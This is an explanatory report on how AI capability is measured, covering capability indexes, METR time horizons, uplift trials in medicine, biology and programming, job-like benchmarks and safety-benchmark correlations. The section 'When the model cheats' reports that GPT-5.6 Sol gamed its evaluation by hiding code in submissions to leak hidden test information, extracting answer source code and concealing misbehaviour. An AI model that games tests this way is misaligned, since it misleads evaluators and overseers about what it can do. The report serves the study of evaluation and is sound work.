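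The researchers tested their method for detecting such changes on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But when the data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The researchers recommend using it to flag a possible acceleration for closer study, not as proof.

Epoch AI later compared the ECI with three other measures. Two of them, time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, also showed an acceleration around 2024. Like the ECI, both mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reasoning training works best. The third, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

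A stronger claim came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark index the company uses, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress had become about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

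The result depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can use. The blogger thezvi accepts the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Which explanation is right matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

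### Measuring tasks in human time

An ECI score of 150 means little to someone who has never used GPT-5. METR's measure is easier to understand because it is expressed in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

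The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them under the same conditions as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The professionals do not know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knows the code may need much less time.

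Each model then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. A model with a two-hour horizon may have a better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

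The original paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) remeasured 14 models with the larger suite, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. By May 2026, though, the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

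Adding longer tasks is expensive. If two people each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

METR published an update in November with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

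The same update contains the clearest evidence of what the horizon misses. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both kinds of work are hard to grade automatically, whereas the tasks used to measure the horizon have clear instructions and automatic tests. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when reviewers judged their work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

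Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to extend the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### From 50% to 99% reliability

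Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which was 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The 50% and 80% horizons determine the whole curve, so the horizons it implies at higher success rates can be calculated.

At 50%, the odds of success are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. To get from one to the other, the task has to become 5.16 times shorter, since 16 hours divided by 3 hours 6 minutes is 5.16. For any other odds, the curve gives

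t = 16 hours ÷ 5.16^(ln(odds) / ln 4).

At a 95% success rate, the odds are 19 to 1 and the exponent is ln 19 / ln 4, or 2.12, so the task must be about 33 times shorter than 16 hours, or roughly half an hour. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, the exponent is 3.31, and the task must be about 230 times shorter, or roughly four minutes.

These values are extrapolated from a lower bound, not measured. The 50% horizon could be well above 16 hours. If the 80% horizon stays the same, a longer 50% horizon makes the curve flatter, so the tasks a model can do with high reliability get shorter.

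| Success rate | Task length if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Task length if it is 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95% | about 29 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | under 1 minute |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would make the estimate unreliable. If 1% of the short tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not score more than 99% on them. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the ones it reports. The 99% horizon would then also double every few months, but from a much lower starting level.

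Nguyen and Fithian's work gives another reason to treat the bottom rows with caution. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, the range that contains most of the extrapolated figures. The calculation does show that a model with a horizon of two working days can still be unreliable on a task that takes a person half an hour, but the four-minute figure is too uncertain to plan around.

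### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a number for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

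METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

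The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of how to score cheating can change the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in the test as the same skill as doing the work. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. METR was therefore using the trend to support a new measurement, although the trend is supposed to be derived from such measurements.

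### Whether capability has a unit

Unlike a ranking, both measures seem to show how much better one model is than another. A serious objection is that capability has no natural unit, so neither measure can show this.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 capability scores of 1.60, 2.51 and 2.65, so the step from GPT-4 to o3 is 6.5 times as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. The paper's formula converts those scores to time horizons of about 4, 108 and 181 minutes, which makes the first step only 1.4 times as large as the second. The order of the models is the same on both scales, and no test result can show which scale has the right spacing.

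The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. This choice assumes that an improvement from 50% to 73% on any benchmark is as large as one from 88% to 95%. That is a reasonable convention, but another curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

Claims that progress is accelerating have the same weakness. Suppose the best models of three successive years have scores (C) of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Plotting e^C instead gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so progress appears to speed up, while plotting ln C gives 0, 0.7 and 1.1, so it appears to slow down. This is roughly why the ECI chart looks like a straight line and the time horizon chart curves sharply upward. By the paper's formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon every year.

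Treating minutes of time horizon as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. By this measure, that single update added 426 minutes, a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The argument does not rule out every claim about acceleration. If the speed of progress suddenly doubles one month, any smooth change of scale stretches the progress measured just before and just after by the same factor, so the speed still doubles. A different unit therefore could not remove a sharp break like the one Epoch AI places in April 2024, but it could easily change a comparison between periods years apart, such as the claim that Anthropic now achieves in one year what used to take two.

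But a sharp break can also come from a change in the tests. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, around the same time as many new mathematics and programming benchmarks, which suit them particularly well. If those benchmarks separate reasoning models more sharply than the older ones separated earlier models, the index could rise faster even if the pace of general progress stayed the same. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the leading models moved from the first to the second at about the time their horizons began to grow faster. The two measures may therefore share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it appears. Models probably did start to improve faster at programming and mathematics in 2024, but there is little evidence that they did so at other kinds of work.

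Defenders of the time horizon can reply that hours, unlike index points, are a natural unit. An hour is the same length whoever measures it, the scale has a true zero, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Someone asking whether AI can take over a day's work wants to know about tasks of that length rather than about underlying capability.

METR's time horizons depend on how fast the people it timed worked. If METR had hired people who worked half as fast, every horizon would be twice as long. The doubling time would stay the same, provided that those people were slower by the same factor on every task. Nguyen and Fithian also show that making tasks ten times longer does not always make them harder by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they find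 that METR's published figures match their own estimates of general ability almost perfectly, and more closely than the figures match their improved estimates of time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be closer to an index of ability labelled in hours than to a measurement of time. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the relationship between time and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than the current ones.

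A time horizon alone can't tell us how much money a model's work is worth, though money is also a natural unit and closer to what most people want to know. Suppose a 16-hour task is worth $1,600 and a model completes it half the time. If the customer can see at once whether the result is right, each attempt is worth $800 on average, before subtracting the cost of running the model. If checking the result takes six hours at $100 an hour, that value falls to $200, and if it takes eight hours, the value falls to zero.

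The gap between tests and paid work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. He argues that models complete much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, and that the difference is growing. He finds that the length of tasks models completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart suggested. He mainly criticizes the forecasts, and he credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it. Still, his criticism suggests that task length is a good measure of capability only when the tasks resemble the work someone wants done.

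### Intent, harm, access and use

Even with a perfect unit, neither measure would show what a model tries to do. METR usually gives a score of zero both to a model that cheats on a task and to one that honestly fails it. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported in words that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, because the time horizon can't record this. Similarly, METR (2026) examined how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research but did not try to assess its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

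The length of a task also doesn't show how much damage it could do. A person can delete a company's database in less than a minute, while writing a harmless computer game may take weeks. The ECI likewise gives no extra weight to dangerous skills, so a model that improves at chemistry can gain the same number of points as one that improves at geometry.

Access to a model doesn't affect its score on a capability index or its task time horizon. A model kept for a company's own staff, one sold with strict safeguards and one that anyone can download and modify would all get the same results if they performed equally well on the tests. Like a single benchmark score, both measures also leave out exposure and cost.

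## What changes when people and organisations use the systems

Benchmarks, capability indexes and time horizons measure what an AI system does when testers give it a task. Most people use AI to help with their own work, and what matters to them is uplift, the difference access to a system makes to what a person or group achieves. Someone who asks the wrong questions gets little uplift from a model with an excellent score, while a model with a mediocre score may help a lot if its user has nobody else to ask.

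### How researchers measure uplift

The most reliable method is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI, then compare the groups on an outcome they fixed in advance. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, they can report the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the risk ratio:

RR = p₁ / p₀.

If 30% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, the difference is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. When success is rare, the ratio can be large even though the difference is tiny. If two people per thousand succeed with AI and one per thousand without it, the risk ratio is 2 and the difference is 0.1 percentage points.

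Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI often differ from those who don't. They may be more skilled or enthusiastic, and would have done better without it. Choosing the outcome measure in advance stops researchers from picking the most flattering result afterwards. If AI had no effect and a team tested 20 unrelated outcomes, it could expect about one to look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

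A trial that took search engines, videos and books away from the control group would overstate how much a chatbot helps, because people without one can still use those sources.

### Medical advice for the public

In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at Oxford tested whether chatbots help members of the public make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of patients and had to name a condition that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

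On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases respectively, no better than the control group. A benchmark would have measured only the models' performance on their own.

Much of the problem was communication. Participants often gave the models incomplete information, and they did not always pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The chance of a good outcome is roughly a product of three others:

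P(success) = P(user explains enough) × P(model answers correctly) × P(user follows the right advice).

If these three probabilities were 70%, 95% and 60%, the user would succeed 40% of the time, and a perfect model would raise that only to 42%. With the same model, raising the first and last probabilities to 90% would increase the user's success rate to 77%. A medical benchmark normally supplies all the relevant symptoms and grades the answer directly, so it measures only the second probability.

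The patients were fictional, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. The models also date from 2024. A newer chatbot could improve the first term by asking better questions, even with no more medical knowledge, but a higher score on a test of medical knowledge would not show that improvement.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has a similar gap between test scores and practical help. AI models beat experts on some tests of laboratory knowledge, so governments and AI companies worry that the models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices do laboratory work to test whether AI models helped them.

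The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to order from a list that included irrelevant ones.

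Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial provides no evidence that AI helped people finish the whole sequence, but it can't rule out a large effect. With so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the completion rate less than half the time.

The AI group did better on partial results. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but this comparison is less reliable because attendance came after random assignment. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group than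 in the other group reached the step.

Because there were so few completions, the team added an analysis after the trial that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a fall of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

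Chat transcripts suggest why better scores did not lead to more completed tasks. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but ordered the correct materials about as often as the control group. They did try to use the models, writing an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. Both groups still named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was learning to handle the equipment.

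### Programmers with and without AI

Software developers are easier to study because they already use AI every day and record most of what they do. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

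METR (2026) started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. A negative number in the table means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten from the original group | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
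| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Work that would take the original developers an hour without AI took them about 71 minutes with it in the first study and 49 in the later one. Neither of the later estimates excludes a slowdown, but METR believes that both probably understate the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

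Leaving tasks out of a study can greatly change its estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the longest task out of the study, the saving appears to be 10%.

How much the real study missed is uncertain. A reanalysis posted on a forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), filled in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high guesses and estimated an overall speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data. That estimate depends on the guesses, but it is still much smaller than the speed-ups people report for themselves. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate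 was that AI made them three times as fast.

The same people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which are often less important. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which developers had been wrong even about whether AI helped.

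Time is also an incomplete measure of the outcome. Some developers in the second study told METR that the quality of their code or the amount of testing differed between the two conditions. Someone who worked on a second task while an AI agent finished the first also could not easily say how long either took.

Code that passes its tests may still be unfit for use. METR asked maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. The models had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected fixes might have needed only small changes. But someone still has to read the code and ask for those changes, and benchmark scores don't measure that person's time.

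### A company that set out to double its output

Trials with a few dozen people can't show what happens when a whole company adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

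The company did not assign AI at random, and its early adopters had already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with his or her own earlier record. They also subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 after adopting AI, a 1.4-fold increase, while those colleagues go from 10 to 12.5, a 1.25-fold increase. The gain linked to AI is then 1.4 / 1.25 = 1.12, or 12%. Their basic model does the same with logarithms:

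log(y_it) = α_i + β₁ Adopted_it + β₂ Post_t + ε_it.

Here y_it is the number of pull requests from developer i in month t, and α_i is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, Post marks the months after the company set its goal, and ε_it is the remaining variation. A β₁ of 0.113 means 12% more pull requests, since e^0.113 is 1.12.

The real gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with use. It reached 1.5-fold with the strictest correction for changes over time, and it took about nine months of use to reach twofold. The company as a whole came close to its goal in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

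This is strong evidence that AI increased the amount of code the company produced, though the size of the effect is less certain. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, and some might have used it more because they had more code to write. The company also paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound rather than a typical case. Even at this company, the gain was concentrated in code written since 2022 and barely visible in older projects.

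With the increase, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing a larger share of the changes than people were, and when people did review changes, they increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging, so there is no sign yet that quality fell. But reviewers also learn how the code works by reading it, and a count of merged pull requests does not measure whether they are learning less.

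Goodhart's law may apply here too, because a company that rewards merged pull requests gives reviewers a reason to approve them quickly. He et al. ruled out some obvious ways of inflating the count, but could not tell how much the extra pull requests were worth to customers.

Review is one example of a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. If writing code takes up a share f of the work on a product and AI makes that part k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

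S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If writing code takes 40% of the time and AI triples the speed of that part, the whole job gets only 1.36 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would be only 1.67 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers.

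Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. A coding benchmark would at best capture the rise in coding activity. The gap may narrow as companies reorganise around faster coding, as the company with the twofold goal did when it automated much of its reviewing.

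### Tests that resemble a job

Benchmark makers have responded by making their tasks more like paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of over 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which ask for documents such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Epoch AI explains that an expert scores each answer by comparing it with a professional's work, without knowing which is which. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of cases, according to the blog post *GDPVAL* (2025).

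That result does not mean that the model could do nearly half of a professional's job. Epoch AI notes that the tasks take people about a day but are self-contained. One example, which *GDPVAL* reproduces, asks for a sample of a bank's figures for an audit. The instructions list the parts of the bank that have had problems and the measures that carry more risk. A real auditor might have to get this information from old reports or a colleague, and might not know at first that it existed.

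*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a test that is meant to replace GDPval and requires models to find such things out for themselves. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which released the test on November 2. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and software engineering. In one finance task, according to Under30CEO, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to search roughly 2,000 files for the relevant facts. The usual time limit is eight hours.

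| | GDPval | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 44 occupations in nine industries | 11 fields where advanced AI might earn the most |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 206 |
| Context | In the prompt and attached files | The model has to look for it |
| What the score means | Share of answers at least as good as a professional's | Share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the fields |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (September 2025) | 12.0% (November 2026) |

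Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Since each field counts equally, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 14.7% in the other nine fields.

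The 88% failure rate doesn't apply to office work in general, because SemiAnalysis wanted very difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues discuss how hard it is to write tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time for the right reasons. They also chose fields where they expect advanced AI to make the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The 14 firms that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI companies, Tamindir notes, so they benefit if people believe that models still have a lot to learn.

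Low scores on GDPx can also reflect a model's safeguards rather than its ability. Safety classifiers lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first. Refusals should count when measuring what a customer can get from the product, but not when measuring what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

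Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase from Artificial Analysis, supports Kan and colleagues' point about context. It spreads the information for projects lasting several weeks over thousands of messages, emails and transcripts. The best model when the benchmark launched, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed important files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that became clear only from reading several sources together. A manager could easily overlook such a mistake, since finding it means going back through the same files.

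Checking a model's work can cost more than running the model. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $51 per GDPx task and Gemini 4 Carbon about $16, or roughly $430 and $150 per successful task at their success rates. But a customer with no answer key has to find the successes among the failures. At Opus's 12% success rate, this takes about eight checks for each success. If each check takes a specialist an hour, at $100 an hour, a successful result costs around $1,260 including the checks, so a specialist doing the whole job for $800 would be cheaper. If the success rate rose to 50%, the cost per successful result would fall to about $300.

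GDPval and GDPx both test the model alone, so neither measures uplift. A model that scores zero on the finance tasks might still help a junior banker, who could use it to search the 2,000 files and then do the rest without it. The benchmark would then understate the model's value. GDPval could overstate a model's value if people who don't know the subject accept a polished document that contains a serious mistake.

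### Counting tokens

Companies that can't easily measure uplift often measure use instead. Tokens are an especially convenient measure because the supplier already counts how many each employee's AI tools process, for billing. Some technology companies have ranked staff on leaderboards by token use.

The count made some sense when organisations only wanted to know whether people had tried the tools, but using it as a target rewards waste. An employee can climb the leaderboard by pasting in long documents that the model does not need, running several agents on the same problem or leaving one running overnight on work nobody needs, while someone who gets the answer with one good question will rank near the bottom.

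Heavy use isn't good evidence of benefit either. In the biology trial, participants who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the interval was wide enough that a moderate relationship is still possible. He and colleagues did find that developers' output rose with accumulated use, and they cite earlier research in which Microsoft engineers produced about 40% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of AI use. But engineers may use AI more in weeks when they have more to do, and practice with a tool is different from the number of tokens it consumes. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games, described earlier, a better harness nearly tripled the score while the model produced a sixth as much output, so a leaderboard based on token use would have recorded the improvement as a decline.

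### When the results arrive too late

The strongest objection to uplift trials is that they take so long that the models have changed by the time anyone reads the results. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly argue for GDPval, which measures capability directly, because data on how people adopt AI lag behind what it can do.

| Study | AI or period studied | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford medical trial | Models from 2024 | 2026 |
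| METR's first developer trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| METR's second developer study | From August 2025 | February 2026 |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | July 2026 |

The biology trial was published six months after its last session. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. Findings from developer studies can also become outdated quickly. METR first found that AI slowed developers down, but within a year it estimated that AI sped up some of the same developers, though that estimate was uncertain.

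A null result goes out of date sooner than a positive one, because a later model might help novices even if the tested one did not. If a trial shows that a model does help them, a better model will probably help at least as much, unless its developer adds safeguards that block the help. A regulator can therefore treat a positive result as a lasting warning, but can take reassurance from a null result only about the models in the trial and others that are no better.

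However, a higher benchmark score does not necessarily make a null result obsolete. The reason for the result is a better guide than its date to how long it will hold. The models in the Oxford trial already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time without a human, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. Any improvement had to come from better conversations between people and models, and a new trial would be needed to show it. In biology, by contrast, the models made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials that a more capable model might avoid.

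Trials can also be too short for people to learn to use a system well. At the company He and colleagues studied, a trial lasting a few weeks would have shown a gain of about 12%, and one lasting nine months would have shown a gain of about 100%. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training with AI and eight weeks of practice, but someone determined to misuse a model might practise for much longer.

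Faster trial designs are less convincing in some ways. METR is considering short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. It is also considering fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would be less like their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of them might refuse to take part.

Researchers who use company records don't have to take AI away from anyone, and they can study much longer periods. But He and colleagues needed to know how each developer had worked before using AI, and no such record exists for new programmers who have always worked with it.

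## How far capability scores reveal whether a system behaves safely

An AI system can do well in an uplift trial and still lie to some users, help a criminal or delete files that its owner told it to leave alone. Developers test for this kind of behaviour with safety benchmarks, and often publish the results next to their capability scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the two kinds of score measure different things. If a safety score mostly reflects general ability, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety without doing anything specific to make the model safer, which the paper calls safetywashing.

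### Comparing safety scores with capability

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

capability of model i = Σ w_j B_ij.

B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is the benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. With two benchmarks whose scores tended to rise and fall together, each weight would be 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, while a model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second would score 0. In the real data, this single score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so it is a reasonable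 summary of general ability.

Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. A correlation of 82% is the same as ρ = 0.82.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
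| MT-Bench | Conversation that another language model rates highly | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that come with tricks to get past safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and the pursuit of power in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −88% |

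Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. ETHICS correlated with general capability more closely than two capability benchmarks typically did with each other (67.5% on average). Training compute alone correlated almost as strongly, at 82% with ETHICS and 83% with TruthfulQA, so anyone who knew how much compute each model used could have guessed much of either ranking.

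ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a morally wrong choice, while MACHIAVELLI tests whether it makes one. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the two benchmarks' correlations with capability scores have opposite signs, though they warn against relying on the distinction without measuring. Some later evidence supports the distinction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes that several independent benchmarks found agents that recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

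The formula used for scoring can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, the score splits into two parts:

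Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

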